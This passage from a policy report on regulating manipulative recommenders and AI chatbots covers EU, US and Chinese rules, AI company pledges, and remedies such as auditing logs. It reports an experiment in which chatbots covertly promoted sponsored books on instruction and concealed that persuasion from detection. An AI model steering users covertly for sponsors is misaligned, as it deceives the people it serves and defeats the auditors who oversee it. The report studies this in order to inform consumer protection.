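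The EU Digital Fairness Act would address preference shifts to some extent. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would explicitly count as a commercial decision, so the rules could apply to a feed that keeps people watching without selling them anything. Article 17 mostly requires an off switch for features such as autoplay and uninterrupted scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered but rejected turning such features off by default, partly out of concern for business models and consumer experience. In the public consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features to be opt-in.

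Apple, Google and TikTok argued in the consultation on the Digital Fairness Act that existing law already addresses the harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Their argument is fair for the unlabelled kettle but less convincing for shopping agents, which Busch and colleagues list among the gaps in current law. The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on advertising covers only minors and sensitive personal data, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

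### Rules in the United States and China

The main federal rule in the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, long predates recommenders and bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used the law against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The FTC alleged that LendEDU called its rankings objective while selling positions in them, and the company agreed to pay $350,000.

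The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that hides its sponsors. In *The Luring Test*, a nonbinding 2023 blog post, an FTC lawyer wrote that people should know if an AI product's answer is steering them towards something because of a commercial relationship. Section 5 works best against false impressions and is harder to apply to a feed that gradually changes users' tastes without misleading them.

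Stricter rules may conflict with freedom of speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression, but did not decide whether that protection extends to algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. Another ruling could make second opinions easier to get. In August 2026, Legal 500 reports, a federal appeals court lifted an order that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. On the evidence before it, the court held that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems, at least under federal computer fraud law.

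China has had rules specifically for recommendation algorithms in force since March 2022. They cover systems that rank, filter, personalise, dispatch workers or generate content, so they can apply to chatbots as well as feeds. Providers may not use models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They must tell users about the basic principles and purpose of the algorithm, and offer either an option that doesn't target personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Users can also delete the tags a system has attached to them. This right to a non-personalised option is broader than the European one, which applies only to very large services.

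The E-Commerce Law also requires platforms to label products as advertisements if sellers bid for their position, and 2023 rules on internet advertising extend this requirement to reviews and shared experiences with a purchase link. Fines under the algorithm rules are small, at most 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), but regulators can also order a service to suspend updates. From November 2024 to February 2025, four government bodies ran a campaign requiring companies to check their algorithms for problems such as narrowing feeds, manipulated rankings and unfair price differences. Because the authorities set the priorities, these rules also give the state influence over what recommenders promote. On Pettit's view, this replaces one uncontrolled power with another unless users can contest that influence.

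### What AI companies promise

AI companies also publish rules for how their own models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant to "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and it counts selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as steering. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, rules out techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass someone's rational agency". It adds that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong.

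The companies differ on advertising. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for US users of its free and cheapest plans. It promised that the advertisements would be labelled and separate from the answer, and that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The following month, Anthropic announced that Claude would carry no advertising and that advertisers would not influence its responses. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI in most countries to personalise the advertisements and posts they see.

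OpenAI's promise to keep answers independent addresses the more effective form of promotion. In the eBook experiment, a chatbot that argued for sponsored books had a very large effect, while paid placement in a chat had no clear effect on its own. But users can't check whether the answers are independent, and the promise covers only the advertisements that OpenAI sells, not what other businesses do with its models. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic followed instructions in the experiment to promote sponsored titles covertly, so published rules in early 2026 did not stop a business from using these models that way.

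### Restricting the recommendation space

A regulator could instead restrict what a recommender can say, for example by allowing a shopping chatbot only one fixed description per product. The theorem on Increasing Reachability supports this for users whose responses don't change, because removing a message never adds to what the recommender could lead them to do. The eBook experiment offers weaker support, because the chatbots that wrote their own descriptions also had different instructions.

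Limiting a recommender system to naming one option doesn't control which option it promotes. A navigation app that can only name one of three routes can still send a trusting driver down any of them, and a shopping app paid to promote a kettle only has to recommend it once.

A smaller recommendation space also makes advice less useful. If the booking site knows a resort's quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and shares the traveller's interests, it can use *N* messages to divide the scale into *N* equal parts. The traveller's average loss is then 1/(12*N*²), which is 0.083 with one message, 0.021 with two and 0.0008 with ten. A cap of two messages would not affect wary customers of the biased site described earlier, which could credibly send only two messages anyway. It would protect people who trust a biased site, but customers of an honest site would get less precise advice. For example, a traveller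 in a wheelchair might never learn that a hotel has a lift, because its one permitted description mentions the view.

Users lose less from a ban on particular kinds of message than from a cap on the number of messages. The proposed European list of dark patterns takes the first approach, and a shopper loses nothing when a site can no longer invent a shortage. But a list can include only tricks that someone has already noticed, and a language model can search for other wording with the same effect.

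### Separating payments and restricting the objective

Keeping paid content apart from advice requires little attention from users, though they may have to pay for a service that advertisers would otherwise subsidise. The evidence suggests that keeping payments from influencing answers works better than merely labelling the results. Even full separation does not address a company's other interests. A shop may favour its own brand without a sponsor paying it to. An assistant trained on users' later behaviour might also learn to give answers that lead to more clicks on the advertisements beside them, although no advertiser influenced an answer directly.

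Restricting the objective that a recommender optimizes would address the cause of those cases. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that manipulative and addictive designs predictably follow from business models that depend on engagement. The simulations with a penalty on preference shifts suggest that changing the objective can work, but that it substantially reduces engagement. Some of the lost engagement is presumably time people were glad to spend, so users would lose something too.

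It is hard to find a good objective to replace viewing time. A company told to stop maximising it might maximise return visits instead, which would reward many of the same habits. User ratings are also unsafe, because people in the coffee and hotel studies liked plain explanations that barely changed what they chose, and most participants in the study by Sabour and colleagues found a manipulative agent helpful. A rule about payments, like the one for shopping agents, does not require anyone to define a good objective. It gives companies a reason to choose a business model with fewer conflicts of interest and leaves them free to decide what to optimise.

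### Less data and a non-personalised option

A recommender that has no data about a user can't select the messages that will work on that person. In the Q-learning model, this removes the whole advantage of a large recommendation space. Evidence from people is less clear. GPT-4's tailored political messages were no more persuasive on average than one good message for everyone, so limiting its access to personal data might have made little difference. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, both the neutral and manipulative agents had the participants' personality scores, so the results can't show how much those scores helped the manipulative agents.

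Limiting the data a recommender keeps can make its advice worse and possibly dangerous, as when a recipe app can't remember an allergy. These limits also don't cover what people reveal during a conversation. Someone who asks a chatbot for a loan "before Friday" has revealed an urgent need that could be used to manipulate them, even if the chatbot has no profile of them.

Letting users choose a non-personalised version keeps the benefits of personalisation for people who want them. The best evidence on turning personalisation off comes from an experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). It moved a random group of consenting users to a feed with the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, so the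 usual ranking did affect behaviour. But they also saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not change detectably over three months. Turning personalisation off therefore does not necessarily improve the advice. A non-personalised list can also steer people, for instance by putting the same sponsored kettle first for everyone.

An option also helps only those who use it. Few people change a default, as the pension example showed, and Meta's apps kept undoing the choice of those who did. Domínguez de Olazábal expects companies to make the controls tiresome and then cite users' frustration as a reason to weaken the law, as happened with cookie banners. Making the plainer version the default would protect more people but give worse suggestions to the many who never look at the settings.

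### Opening the logs to auditors

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for independent audits and to give approved researchers access to some data. Bekavac and Mayer's work on X suggests that published code isn't enough for an audit, since the parts that filter and rank posts depended on models and settings that X had not released. An auditor of a shopping chatbot would need records of the products it considered, the messages it sent, the payments involved and the measure it was trained to increase.

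Auditors could detect manipulation by comparing records of many conversations. In the eBook experiment, the chatbots gave unsponsored books flat descriptions far more often than sponsored ones, a pattern no single customer could have seen. This method works less well when advisers conceal their persuasion. Most of that gap disappeared when the models had instructions to do so, and the sponsored books still sold well.

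An auditor needs a baseline to measure influence. A company could give a random 1% of customers neutral descriptions and compare their choices with everyone else's. Because the comparison group would be so large, about 800 people in the neutral group would be enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. That would take about 80,000 customers in total, which a large shop could reach quickly. Small services might have to use a larger share. Measuring shifts in preferences would require keeping the same people in the neutral group for months.

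Audits can compromise users' privacy, because conversations with a chatbot can include health problems, debts and family quarrels, and removing names doesn't always make them anonymous. Auditors could work inside the company's systems and take away only totals, but then they depend on the company to show them complete records. Auditors can also establish that a chatbot has been favouring its sponsors only after the fact, and someone with the power to fine the company or change the system still has to act on the result.
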